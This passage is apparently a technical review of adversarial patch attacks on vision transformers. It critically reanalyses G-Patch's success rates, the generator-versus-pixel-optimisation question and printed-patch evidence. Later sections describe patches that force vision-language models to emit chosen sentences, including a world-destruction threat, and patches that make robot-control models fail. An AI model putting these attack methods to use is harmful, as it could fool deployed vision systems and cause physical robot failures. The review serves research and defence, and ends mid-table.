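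| Patch side in pixels | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 8.2 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 | 12.8 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

The rates in the bottom row are very high for a targeted attack that uses one patch for all pictures. However, Shao's summary of the ViT-B/16 result, a success rate of over 90% with a patch covering approximately 10% of the image, is generous. The only patch that passed 90% on that model covers 12.8% of the image. A patch covering exactly 10% would be about 71 pixels wide, and linear interpolation between the results for 64 and 80 pixels gives a success rate of roughly 81% at that width.

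Support for the claim that the patch works "at any position" also depends on the patch's size. Shao reports only averages over random positions. An 80-pixel patch fails so rarely on ViT-B/16 that few positions can be safe from the attack. On ViT-L/16, the same size fails 11.3% of the time. This could mean that it always fails at about 29 of the 256 grid offsets, but the failures may just as well be spread evenly across offsets or depend on the image. The results for 48-pixel patches don't support the claim on either ViT.

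ViT-L/16 was harder to fool than ViT-B/16 at every patch size, and Shao concludes that larger models have an inherent advantage. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that. Both training runs lasted 40 epochs, and the generator may need more than that to find a good patch for the larger model.

Shao does not name the target classes, give the number of test pictures or report repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how precise these figures are. If Shao picked the best patch using the test pictures, the rates are slightly too high. This could matter for differences of a few percentage points, but hardly for the jump from 6.7% to 97.1%.

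Noselidze, in a student project at Charles University in Prague, implemented the method separately, trained G-Patches of 64 and 80 pixels, and reports consistently high success rates. The patches also transferred to other models, more easily within a family of models than between families. Patches trained on a mixture of ViTs and CNNs transferred better between families. Shao, by contrast, describes transfer between models as ineffective and attributes this to how different the patches for Swin and the ViTs look, but gives no transfer rates.

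Noselidze also made smaller patches, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and placed them at random, exactly over a token's cell, or on the point where cells meet. Placements based on the token layout did better than random ones. For small patches, position relative to the grid still seems to matter even when a generator makes the patch.

### Brightness, colour and noise

Shao next used digital tests to measure how well the 80-pixel patches tolerate the kinds of change that printing and lighting introduce. The first test limited the patch's brightness by lowering k in the final function. With values from 0 to 0.8 instead of 0 to 1, the success rate on ViT-B/16 was 91.6%. With half the original range, the rate stayed above 80% of its original value. Swin-B was even easier to fool with dim patches, and its rate stayed at 99.6% with the range from 0 to 0.8.

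In the colour test, Shao added a constant to every pixel in some of the colour channels of these slightly dimmed patches. Two such changes gave success rates of 90.9% and 90.7% on ViT-B/16, and 98.9% and 99.7% on Swin-B. Shao concludes that the patches do not rely on colour information, but the test supports a narrower conclusion, because adding a constant preserves every difference between pixels within a channel. For example, a patch with red and green stripes would keep those stripes under a tint.

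The patch embedding makes it clear why such a tint might do little harm. If δ is the constant added to channel c, entry k of the token for a completely filled cell changes by

Δy_k = δ Σ W_k(i, j, c)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions i and j in the cell. This amount does not depend on the pattern in the cell or on the grid offset. Every filled cell's token therefore moves by the same vector, and the differences between those tokens remain as they were. To find out whether the patches need colour, one would have to remove it, for instance by turning the patch grey.

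The last test added random noise to patches with values from 0 to 0.6. Shao gives the noise's strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which lower numbers mean more noise. The middle column converts this ratio to the noise's power as a share of the patch's power.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise power relative to the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10% | 83.4% |
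| 7 dB | 20% | 81.6% |
| 5.2 dB | 30% | 69.1% |
| 4 dB | 40% | 56.2% |

The published table lists these four figures twice, once for ViT-B/16 and once for Swin-B. Two such different models would not agree to a tenth of a point at four noise levels, so one row is almost certainly a copying error. The figures probably belong to ViT-B/16, because 83.4% with little noise continues the decline in that model's rate as the brightness range shrinks, whereas Swin-B's rate had not dropped at the range from 0 to 0.8. If so, Swin-B's response to noise is unknown.

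Shao describes the 7 dB level as a 20% random colour drift. If the ratio has its usual meaning, 20% refers to power, and the typical size of the noise is √0.2, or about 45%, of the typical pixel value in the patch, so the test was harder than the description suggests. But random noise is a poor model of some printing errors, because a printer tends to shift all similar colours in the same direction. Shao later printed patches and photographed them beside objects.

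### Why a slightly larger patch does so much better

On ViT-B/16, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 69.6% when the patch grew from 48 to 64 pixels. One plausible reason, which Shao did not test, is that a larger patch completely fills more grid cells. In most positions the patch is misaligned with the grid on both axes, and it then fills four cells at 48 pixels, nine at 64 and 16 at 80. The number of filled cells quadruples from the smallest patch to the largest, while the area does not quite triple. The attacker controls everything that goes into a token only when the patch fills its cell, because the rest of a partly covered cell comes from a picture the attacker hasn't seen.

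Swin offers a rough check on this idea because its input cells are only four pixels wide, so a misaligned patch loses much less of its area to partly covered cells. A 48-pixel patch that is off the grid on both axes completely fills 121 of Swin's cells, or 84% of the number it would fill if aligned, compared with 44% for ViT-B/16. For an 80-pixel patch, the shares are 90% for Swin and 64% for ViT-B/16. If the number of completely filled cells were the main reason for the steep rise, enlarging the patch should help much less against Swin.

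Swin's success rates start too high for a direct comparison, so it is fairer to compare the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Enlarging the patch from 48 to 64 pixels multiplied the odds by about 32 for ViT-B/16 and 21 for Swin-B, and going from 64 to 80 multiplied them by about 15 and 8. The odds rose more for the ViT both times, as the idea predicts, but they also rose a lot for Swin, so filled cells probably explain at most part of the rise. A larger patch also gives the attacker more pixels to choose and hides more of the true object, which helps against any model.

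Breaking down the results by grid offset would help show whether the number of completely filled cells matters. A 48-pixel patch fills four cells at most random positions, but six or nine at the roughly 12% of positions that are aligned with the grid on at least one axis. If the few successes at that size came mostly from aligned positions, the additional filled cells would be the likely cause.

### Is Swin robust to patches or easy to fool?

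Swin-B was the easiest of Shao's three models to fool at every size, but Gu and colleagues had found Swin as robust as CNNs and clearly more robust than plain ViTs. Shao did not test a CNN, so the two studies disagree only about how Swin compares with plain ViTs.

Patch size is the most obvious difference. Gu and colleagues used a patch of 16×16 pixels, and Shao's smallest patch has nine times that area. Gu and colleagues attributed Swin's robustness to its small attention windows, but those windows give limited protection against larger patches. In the first stage of Swin, as Liu and colleagues designed it, each window is only 7 tokens of 4 pixels each, or 28 pixels, wide. A patch of 64 or 80 pixels therefore always covers at least one window completely, and the tokens in that window can attend only to the patch.

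Deeper in the network, small windows can even help a large patch. In Swin's third stage, which contains 18 of Swin-B's 24 layers, each merged token represents 16×16 pixels, as in ViT-B/16. Each token attends to the 49 tokens in its window, compared with 197 in the ViT. An 80-pixel patch inside one window fills the area of at least 16 tokens, which is about a third of the window but only 8% of the ViT's tokens. The windows therefore concentrate the patch's influence as well as confining it. The confinement ends in the last stage, where one window covers the whole image of 7×7 tokens. This is a geometric argument, and nobody has measured the attention in Swin under a G-Patch.

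The patches also differed. Gu and colleagues made a new patch for each picture and counted any wrong answer as a success, while Shao needed one patch that produced a chosen class in every picture. Shao's task is harder against any model, so the added difficulty can't by itself make Swin look weak. But a universal patch could change the ranking if Swin relies more on local texture, because the patch can add the same texture to every picture. Shao favours a similar explanation, citing earlier work by Rulin Shao and colleagues, who reported that a stronger emphasis on low-level features can raise accuracy but reduce robustness. The comparison included only one Swin model, so the explanation remains untested.

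Swin's input grid also has smaller cells than ViT-B/16's, 4 pixels wide instead of 16, although Shao's table labels the model "SWIN-B/16". A patch can therefore sit at only 16 different offsets from the input grid, not 256, which should make it much easier for one set of pixels to work at all of them. The coarser borders deeper in the network reduce this advantage. Small cells can't explain the robustness that Gu and colleagues found, because their patch also lined up with Swin's cells and filled exactly 16 of them.

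The most likely explanation combines patch size and input cell size. A one-cell patch is too small to overcome Swin's windows, but a patch of 48 pixels or more is large enough, and Swin's small input cells then make it easier to attack from random positions than a plain ViT. Training could also contribute, since Gu and colleagues trained their own models and Shao downloaded pretrained ones.

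## Whether the generator or the random placement removes the constraint

Either the generator or the random placement during training could explain why G-Patch works off the grid. Shao credits the generator with overcoming the alignment problem. But the 2023 paper doesn't test optimizing pixels directly with random placement, or training a generator with a fixed position, so its success rates can't show which change mattered. Size could also be a reason, since G-Patches are much larger than the one-cell patches of earlier attacks.

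### The workshop ablation

The most direct evidence for the generator comes from the 2024 workshop version, *Designing Physical-World Universal Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Its abstract reports an ablation study in which direct optimisation, the earlier method, gave no reliable attack at random locations. The abstract explains that a generator is used because random locations make the problem more complex, so the attack needs more capacity to learn. It also reports that, under simulated physical noise, G-Patch had targeted success rates of over 90%, compared with under 10% for other approaches.

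If directly optimised pixels still failed with the same random placement and number of training steps as the generator, that would be strong evidence that the generator removes the constraint. The abstract doesn't establish that they were tested this way. "Direct optimisation" could also mean optimising a patch at one position and testing it at others, which Gu and colleagues had already shown to fail. The abstract gives no patch sizes or step counts and doesn't name the other approaches. The 90% and 10% figures come from the noise tests, so they may compare complete attacks that differ in several ways.

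Even if the generator and direct pixel optimisation were both tested with random placement, a poorly tuned optimiser could make pixel optimisation look weaker than it is. Lovisotto and colleagues made an ordinary gradient attack much stronger just by adding momentum. Random placement also needs more steps than a fixed position. With one position per step, the 250 steps in their attack could not cover all 256 grid offsets.

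A generator cannot produce any patch that direct optimisation could not also reach. Let F(p) be the average log-probability of the target class over pictures and positions when the patch is p. Then

max_p F(p) ≥ max_θ F(G_θ(z))

because every output of the generator is also a possible setting of the pixels. For an 80-pixel patch, there are 80×80×3 = 19,200 pixel values to set. So the generator can only help by making good patches easier to find, or by steering the search away from patches that fit the training pictures and fail on new ones.

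### Why a convolutional generator might search better

Convolutional generators favour some patterns over others even before training. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used randomly initialised networks to remove noise from pictures and fill in missing parts, without training them on a collection of images. The network's structure was enough to favour natural-looking results. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports that such networks fit a natural image much faster than pure noise. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that these networks fit low spatial frequencies first, so stopping the fitting early filters out fine detail.

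The chain rule shows where this preference comes from. Suppose g is the direction in which the pixels should move to strengthen the attack. Direct optimisation with step size η changes the patch by ηg. A generator changes its weights instead, and the patch then moves by about

Δp ≈ η J Jᵀ g

where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each pixel. In a convolutional generator, one weight affects many pixels, and the steps that enlarge the picture often blend neighbouring values. The factor J Jᵀ then strengthens smooth patterns and weakens fine ones.

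In a toy example, the generator's trainable values are a row of pixels, and its only layer blurs them with the weights ¼, ½, ¼. The blur multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by ½ + ½cos(2π/P). Since J appears twice, the speed of learning is the square of that factor. The table compares this speed with the response of a matching filter in the patch embedding after the wave moves by one pixel. That response is cos(2π/P) times the original response.

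| Wave repeats every | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed, relative to direct optimisation | 0% | 25% | 73% | 93% |
| Response left after a one-pixel shift | −100% | 0% | 71% | 92% |

The patterns that the toy generator learns fastest also best survive a one-pixel shift, which is a good reason to expect a generator to help. But a patch meant to work at any position has to survive much larger shifts. An eight-pixel shift turns the 16-pixel wave upside down, giving a response of −100%, while an 8-pixel wave lines up with itself again. For large shifts, then, repetition matters more than smoothness. Convolutions tend to repeat textures because they apply the same weights everywhere, but the values in G-Patch's first feature maps can differ from place to place, so the finished patch may not repeat.

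A ViT might also respond to fine patterns at every offset. One entry of a token can match a wave with a period of P pixels, and another can match the same wave shifted by a quarter of a period. When the wave in the image shifts by s pixels, the two responses are proportional to cos(2πs/P) and sin(2πs/P), so the sum of their squares stays constant. Later layers could combine such pairs to recognise a texture wherever it falls on the grid. If ViTs do this, random placement could lead direct optimisation to a suitable texture without any built-in preference for smoothness. Nobody has measured whether successful patches exploit such pairs.

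The generator's bias toward low frequencies may also weaken as it trains. A network fits low frequencies first, but it can fit fine detail too if it trains for long enough. Shao did not measure how smooth the finished patches were.

### Generators and pixels compared on CNNs

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, compared generators with direct optimisation on two CNNs. In their main attack, a generator redraws one whole picture with faint changes that cause an error. They then rotated the attacked pictures by up to half a degree, which moves the edge of a 224-pixel picture by about one pixel. On Inception v3, the generator's success rate fell from 93% to 59%, while the rate for Carlini and Wagner's pixel-based attack fell from 99% to 7%.

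This suggests that a generator can give some tolerance to small shifts by itself, though part of that tolerance may come from stronger changes to the picture. Viewers found the generator's changes more visible than Carlini and Wagner's in 78% of comparisons. A plain gradient attack with very visible changes also kept a success rate of 72% after the rotation.

The generator had no clear advantage with patches. Gittings and colleagues used it to make universal patches for ten target classes, then pasted them at random locations in about 1,000 test pictures. Across a range of sizes, these patches did about as well as patches made with the direct optimisation of Brown and colleagues. In describing the training, Gittings and colleagues do not mention whether the generator's patches also moved during training. Directly optimised patches still worked at random test locations on these CNNs.

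A study of adversarial clothing gives more support to the generator. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to make a fabric that hides its wearer from a detector whichever part of it the camera sees. Their attack therefore has to work for patches cut from random places in a larger texture. This resembles the grid problem, because each new cut shifts the pattern inside the patch. They attacked YOLOv2, a CNN, and measured average precision, which is 1 without an attack and falls as the attack gets stronger.

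| Texture | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.963 |
| Direct optimisation, 900×900 pixels | 0.855 |
| Direct optimisation, 300×300 pixels, repeating | 0.664 |
| Direct optimisation, 300×300 pixels | 0.606 |
| Generator with random input | 0.470 |
| Generator with optimised, repeating input | 0.362 |

The two repeating textures are the closest match, and there the generator did far better than direct optimisation. But the sizes differ, and the generator has an advantage that it would not have in Shao's task. At each step of direct optimisation, Hu and colleagues cut out a patch of 150×150 pixels and changed only those pixels, which make up a quarter of the smaller textures and less than 3% of the largest. The generator's weights can change at every step, whichever part of the texture it produces. A G-Patch is always visible in full, so direct optimisation would update all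 of its pixels every time.

### Direct optimisation with random placement

The argument for random placement is that it trains the patch directly for the goal of working at any position. The logarithm in the training objective also gives extra weight to positions where the patch fails. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 10% at one grid offset adds 2.3 to the sum, while raising it from 90% to 99% at another adds 0.095. Training therefore concentrates on the worst offsets as long as the optimiser can still make progress there. This holds whether the gradient is used to update the pixels directly or to update a generator.

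The best evidence that optimising pixels directly, without a generator, can be enough on ViTs comes from Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*. They adapted a patch attack on CNN person detectors and optimised a separate patch for each of four ViTs, all with 16-pixel cells. They placed the patches at random positions in both training and testing. During training they also rotated the patches by up to 20 degrees, resized and sheared them, and added creases like those in clothing. These changes make exact alignment with the grid very rare.

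Each model had to decide whether a picture showed a person, and the attack succeeded when the model missed one. The success rates were:

| Pretraining of the ViT | Optimisation steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 4,015 | 66.40% |
| ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, with labels | 3,024 | 40.04% |
| DINO, without labels | 3,039 | 99.97% |
| DINOv3, without labels | 5,328 | 65.17% |

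These results count against the general claim that direct optimisation fails at random locations, but the task was much easier than Shao's. Cools and colleagues resized the patches to between 30% and 60% of the image for testing, while Shao's largest patch covers 12.8%. An upright patch 128 pixels wide, near the bottom of the 30% to 60% range, fills at least 49 of the 196 grid cells wherever it is placed. The models also had only two classes, whereas a G-Patch must make the model predict one particular class out of 1,000.

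Some of the success may come from hiding the person. Cools and colleagues crop the images around single objects with a 15% margin, so a patch of that size can cover much of the person. They leave a study of patch area and position to future work, along with a comparison with random-noise patches. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 40% or even the 99.97% depends on the optimised pattern.

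Their training also included two terms that could do part of a generator's job. One rewards similarity to a chosen picture, and the other penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, a measure known as total variation. Both can discourage patterns that look like noise. The experiment therefore shows that large patches can work without a generator, but it leaves open whether they also work without any pressure towards smoothness. (The published classification loss has a sign error like the one in Shao's paper, since minimising it as printed would make the model more confident that it sees a person.)

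The abstract describes the result as patches transferring from CNNs to ViTs, and the introduction mentions patches made on YOLOv5, a CNN. But in the method section, each ViT supplies the loss for its own patch. In the terms used earlier, this is method transfer, so the results do not conflict with the evidence that finished CNN patches do poorly on ViTs. Cools and colleagues also conclude that larger pretraining collections make a model more resistant. The patch for the ImageNet-21k model had about a quarter fewer optimisation steps than the patch for its ImageNet counterpart, which could explain part of that difference.

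*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) shows that direct optimisation can also succeed on a targeted task with 1,000 classes. The attack selects a location that influences the model's output and where people are unlikely to notice changes. It then adjusts the pixels there until the model predicts the target class with 90% confidence or until it reaches 1,000 steps. With patches of 84×84 pixels, or 14% of the image, Dutta and Zhang report success rates of 99.6% on Swin-Tiny and 99.4% on Swin-B. On Swin-B, a patch covering 2% of the image still succeeded 72.2% of the time.

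Shao's 80-pixel patch did about as well as IAP on Swin-B, at 99.6%, on a harder task. IAP makes a new patch for each picture and chooses its location, so no patch has to work at more than one grid offset. Swin is also a weak test of alignment because its input cells are so small that an 84-pixel patch still covers 400 of them completely when it is off the grid on both axes.

The same paper compares IAP with older attacks on Swin. The method of Brown and colleagues reached 99.8% on Swin-Tiny and 97.9% on Swin-B, and LaVAN reached 99.7% and 100%. GDPA, which uses a generative model, reached only 83.7% and 85.1%. But GDPA also blends its patch into the picture, which makes the attack harder, so its lower figures do not show that generators are worse. The description of the set-up does not give the patch positions, so the results show only that direct optimisation is powerful on Swin.

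Dutta and Zhang used random placement for a printed version of IAP, moving each patch among four positions during training. In photographs of five kinds of object, the average success rate was 70%, counting any wrong answer as a success. Four positions are far fewer than 256 offsets, though printing and changes of viewpoint add further variation.

Some later attacks also use random placement without a generator. They target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single universal patch that moves, rotates and skews at random during training. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimises the pixels of a 50×50 patch on the vision-language model from which the robot's model was built. It chooses the patch's position uniformly at random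 over the image and picks a new one every four camera frames. Neither paper compares this approach with one that uses a generator.

Some evidence also suggests that a generator alone does not remove the constraint. The attack by Kazoom and colleagues uses a generator, but its small patch almost never worked at random positions on ViT-B/16, though it is unclear whether the generator had been trained for those positions. In the student replication from Prague, the small patches also came from a generator and still did better when their placement followed the token grid. The replication did not include patches from direct optimisation, so it cannot show what the generator contributed.

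Random placement is probably the more important of the two changes, at least for large patches. It trains the patch for the positions where it will have to work, and Cools and colleagues used it successfully without a generator. A generator may still make the search easier when the patch is smaller, universal and targeted. Shao tested G-Patch on that task, and the workshop ablation is the only comparison reported for it.

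### The missing experiment

To separate the explanations, someone would have to train eight kinds of universal, targeted patch on the same ViT, covering every combination of direct pixel optimisation or a generator, a fixed or random position, and training with or without a penalty on total variation. ViT-B/16 would be the natural model to attack, with patches 48, 64 and 80 pixels wide so that the results can be compared with Shao's. If the pixel-optimised patches trained with the penalty worked as well as the generator's, smoothness would be the likely reason for the generator's advantage.

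The table lists what each explanation predicts for a large patch. "Yes" means a high success rate at nearly all grid offsets.

| Explanation | Pixels, fixed | Pixels, random | Pixels, random, penalty | Generator, fixed | Generator, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement is enough | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The generator is enough | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Both are necessary | no | no | no | no | yes |
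| Random placement and smoothness are enough | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Equal effort means that each method gets the same number of gradient computations through the victim model, on the same training pictures. Each method also needs its own tuning, because a step size that suits pixel values may be useless for a generator's weights. Repeating the comparison with several target classes and random starting points would show whether a difference between the methods is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

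A third placement option could move the patch at random but only between grid-aligned positions. An 80-pixel patch has 100 of these in a 224-pixel image. Training would then vary the patch's location in the scene but keep its grid offset fixed. If this patch failed off the grid while one trained with fully random placement succeeded, the difference would be due to the variety of offsets rather than the variety of locations.

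The tester would then need to measure each finished patch's success rate separately at each of the 256 offsets. An 80-pixel patch can take between 81 and 100 positions at each offset, so the tester can spread the placements across the picture to keep location from distorting the comparison. With 1,000 pictures per offset, this takes 256,000 classifications per patch. An average alone could hide a few offsets at which the patch always fails. The lowest rate could also mislead, because if the true rate were 90% at every offset, chance alone would bring the lowest of the 256 measured rates down to about 87%.

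Testing patches of random noise and photographs of the target class, at the same sizes and positions, would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture and how much from displaying the target.

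## What printed patches have been shown to do

Before a patch reaches the model, it goes through a printer, a lens, a camera sensor and the software that shrinks the photograph to the model's input size. Each step changes the pixels, and several also change where the patch falls on the grid.

### From paper to token

Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and they add noise. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Donghua Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists these problems along with distortions from the surroundings, such as shadows, rotation and bending. Attackers can compensate for some of the printing errors by penalising colours that a printer cannot produce. A total-variation penalty, which discourages sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, also helps because cameras rarely capture such changes accurately.

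If uniform lighting turns each pixel value x into ax + b, the constant b acts like the tints in the digital tests of G-Patch, and the factor a multiplies the pattern's contribution to the token. Uniform lighting therefore weakens or strengthens the pattern without scrambling it. A shadow across the paper does more damage because a and b then vary from place to place.

The viewing angle changes the patch's shape in the image. A patch that appears 80 pixels wide from straight ahead appears only about 69 pixels wide from 30 degrees to one side, and its nearer edge looks taller than its farther one. Square blocks in the printed pattern become narrow, slanted shapes that no square grid can match.

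The camera then samples the scene as pixels, and software resizes the photograph. A phone photograph may have 4,000×3,000 pixels. One common procedure shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224×224. Each of the model's pixels then averages roughly 12×12 camera pixels, and the edges of the patch's pixels rarely line up with the edges of the model's. The patch's offset from the grid can therefore include a fraction of a pixel, which doesn't happen when an attacker pastes a patch directly into the model's input.

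Shifts of a fraction of a pixel weaken fine patterns most. The two stripe patterns used earlier to illustrate shifts each gave a response of 8 when perfectly placed. After a half-pixel shift, with neighbouring pixels blended equally, the response to the fine stripes falls to 0.25, because black and white average to grey, while the response to the single broad stripe falls only to 7.25. Coarse patterns therefore work better than fine ones when printed, as they do under the small shifts discussed earlier.

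The grid starts at the corner of the cropped image, not the corner of the original photograph. The procedure above also discards about 43% of a 4:3 photograph, so it can cut off part or all of a patch near the edge.

Attackers usually prepare for these changes by simulating them at random during training. Donghua Wang and colleagues give typical ranges, including rotations of up to 15 degrees, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, and shifts of up to 4%. If the 4% refers to image width, the shift in a 224-pixel image is up to about nine pixels in each direction, enough to cover every offset on a 16-pixel grid. The usual preparation for printing would then vary the grid offset even if the attacker never considered the grid.

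### Distance changes the scale as well as the offset

Suppose a printed sheet is 20 cm wide and appears 80 pixels wide from one metre away. It hangs slightly to the right of the centre of the picture, with its left and right edges exactly on grid lines. The camera then moves straight back. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the horizontal positions in pixels are:

| Distance | Left edge | Right edge | Width of sheet | Width of a block printed to fill one cell |
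|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 128.0 | 208.0 | 80.0 | 16.0 |
| 1.10 m | 126.5 | 199.3 | 72.7 | 14.5 |
| 1.25 m | 124.8 | 188.8 | 64.0 | 12.8 |
| 2.00 m | 120.0 | 160.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |

Moving the sheet sideways can correct its position but not its scale. At 1.25 metres, shifting it by 3.2 pixels puts its left edge back at 128 and its right edge at 192, both of which are grid lines. But the pattern was made for five columns of cells and now spans only four, so every token differs from the one the attacker planned.

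With the left edge held in place, the right edge stays within half a pixel of its grid line only if the distance is correct to within about 6 mm.

### When the attacker controls the position

An attacker who can alter the image file can choose exactly where the patch goes. To align it with the grid, the attacker only needs to know how the system resizes and crops its input. If the system shrinks the image, the attacker has to plan for its final size, not its size in the file.

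A fixed camera that faces a fixed object, as on a production line or above a robot's workbench, gives the attacker partial control over alignment. In the example above, one model pixel corresponds to 2.5 mm of paper, so the attacker would have to place the sheet within about 1.25 mm of its target position to keep the error to half a pixel. The sheet would also have to face the camera squarely. A rotation of one degree moves the far end of an 80-pixel edge by 1.4 pixels. Vibration or a change of zoom could also spoil the alignment.

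An attacker with such a camera has little reason to align the patch with the grid, though. Patches can also work off the grid if they are made for an unaligned position, so it is easier to photograph the scene, measure where the sheet will appear and optimise the patch for that position. The camera and the sheet then have to stay where they are.

### G-Patch on paper

Shao printed G-Patches on A4 paper with an HP laser printer, placed them beside objects and photographed them with a Google Pixel 6a phone. Shao tested them on ViT-B/16 because Swin-B had been easier to fool. The photographs show indoor and outdoor scenes from different distances and angles and in different light. Some were taken with the camera tilted or the paper bent, and some of the patches have a reduced brightness range.

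The 2023 paper presents example photographs with the model's predictions, and Shao concludes that the patches work robustly whatever the position, lighting or surrounding objects. But the paper doesn't report a physical success rate, how many photographs Shao took or how many attacks failed. The examples are evidence that a printed patch can fool a ViT without careful alignment, but they don't show how often it does. Even ten successes in ten randomly chosen photographs would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

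Training varied only the patch's position, so if tilted and bent patches succeeded as often as flat ones, the pattern would tolerate changes it wasn't trained on. It's hard to judge this from the examples, because Shao doesn't say how much of each photograph the patch fills. From close up, a sheet of A4 can fill far more of the picture than the 12.8% covered by the largest digital patch. Shao also doesn't compare the patches with a harmless print in the same place.

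The abstract of the 2024 version, *Designing Physical-World Universal Attacks on Vision Transformers*, mentions challenging physical experiments but gives no success rate for them. The success rate of over 90% that it reports comes from simulated noise. The abstract also describes a black-box attack that, unlike the 2023 patches, transfers between models.

### Was G-Patch the first?

Shao's 2023 paper describes G-Patch as the first random-position patch attack on ViTs. That claim is too broad, because Gu and colleagues had already attacked DeiT with patches at random positions in 2021. Their patches were digital and each made for a single image, so Shao's claim could still hold for universal patches with a chosen target class.

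Shao also writes that nobody had previously used a patch designed for ViTs in the physical world, and the 2024 version calls G-Patch the first physical universal attack on ViTs. These claims are plausible for classifiers, since the one-cell attacks of 2021 and 2022 were all digital and no earlier printed patch against a ViT classifier has been found.

For object detectors, the claim is unsettled. Researchers had been printing patches and clothing to evade detectors for years, and Shao cites some of this work without discussing whether any of the attacked detectors contained a transformer. It also depends on what counts as a ViT. An earlier printed attack on DETR, for example, would count only if the definition includes a transformer that processes a CNN's output.

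Few studies so far have tested printed patches on ViT classifiers. Cools and colleagues simulated creases in their patches in 2025 but left printing them to future work. Most of the newer physical evidence comes from larger systems that use a ViT as their image encoder.

### Printed patches against vision-language models

The most detailed numbers for vision-language models come from Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*. They tried to make a model answer with a sentence of their choice, whatever the question. Their victims were LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. (The original Flamingo has a CNN as its image encoder, but its open reproduction has a ViT, and Liu, Chen and Hu describe their models as open-source.)

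The attack needs no access to the model's weights. It starts from an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, makes small random changes and keeps moving in the directions that bring the model's answer closer to the target sentence, using up to 10,000 queries. Liu, Chen and Hu then printed the patches, pasted them into real scenes and took 100 photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target sentence, averaged over classification, captioning and question answering. The digital figures are for photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image collection.

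| Model | "I don't know", digital | "I don't know", printed | "I want to destroy the whole world together", digital | "I want to destroy the whole world together", printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 71.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 82.9 | 69.9 |
| Flamingo | 84.7 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 71.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 86.6 | 73.1 | 82.3 | 70.7 |

Printing lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points. The longer sentence, a threat to destroy the world, is the stronger evidence because a model might output "I don't know" for an unclear photograph without any attack, but would be very unlikely to output the threat. The differences between the four models are too small to mean much with only 100 photographs.

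The high rates are somewhat surprising because the attack changes each pixel of the ordinary picture by at most 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. Donghua Wang and colleagues list random noise of up to 15% among the usual simulations. Such noise partly averages out over a large patch, unlike a printer's colour errors.

During training, Liu, Chen and Hu rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees, changed its size by up to 15% and deformed it slightly. They also shifted, rotated and resized the background. They don't report where the patches appeared in their 100 photographs, or the distances and angles they shot from. According to their formulas, they optimised each patch for one picture and one location, with a penalty for standing out from the surroundings, so the results don't show whether a universal patch would work across pictures and locations. Most patches measured 128×128 pixels,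 but without the full image size it is unclear how much of the picture they covered.

Liu, Chen and Hu also say their attack is the first physical-world attack on vision-language models. But *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) had already reported results on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA for an attack it tested both digitally and physically on ImageNet classes. Their claim holds only if the earlier tests on those two models were purely digital.

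### Patches in view of a robot

Attacks on the vision-language-action models that control robots usually target OpenVLA, which combines two ViTs as its image encoder. An attack succeeds if the robot fails its task, which is easier to cause than making a classifier output one chosen class out of 1,000. One bad movement can also change what the camera sees next, so errors build up.

Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested patches on a real robot arm filmed by one fixed webcam. Their patch pushes the predicted movements as far as possible from the correct ones. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects, they report an attack success rate of over 43%, compared with 100% in simulation. They don't say how often the real arm failed without a patch. In their simulator, OpenVLA failed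 23.5% of the time without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise, so the 43% may include failures that the attack didn't cause.

Taowen Wang and colleagues sheared and rotated the patch at random during training. In the simulator they pasted it at chosen spots where it would not hide the robot or the objects, but they don't describe how its position varied on the real table. Some of their patches look like the joints of a robot arm. A recognisable shape may survive printing and movement better than fine noise does, though they did not test this. Researchers now use this attack to test defences for robot-control models, so far in simulators. Examples include *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) and *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

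The word "physical" in this literature can mislead. Taowen Wang and colleagues use it for patches that they trained on video of real robots and then tested in a simulator. These patches made OpenVLA fail up to 100% of the time, far more often than the printed patch did on the real arm. *When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, follows the same usage. Its patch measures 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image. Lu, Yu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA-7B and tested it on other models, whose weights they did not use. All the figures below are task success rates in a simulator, in per cent:

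| Victim | No patch | Patch trained on simulated video | Patch trained on real video |
|---|---|---|---|
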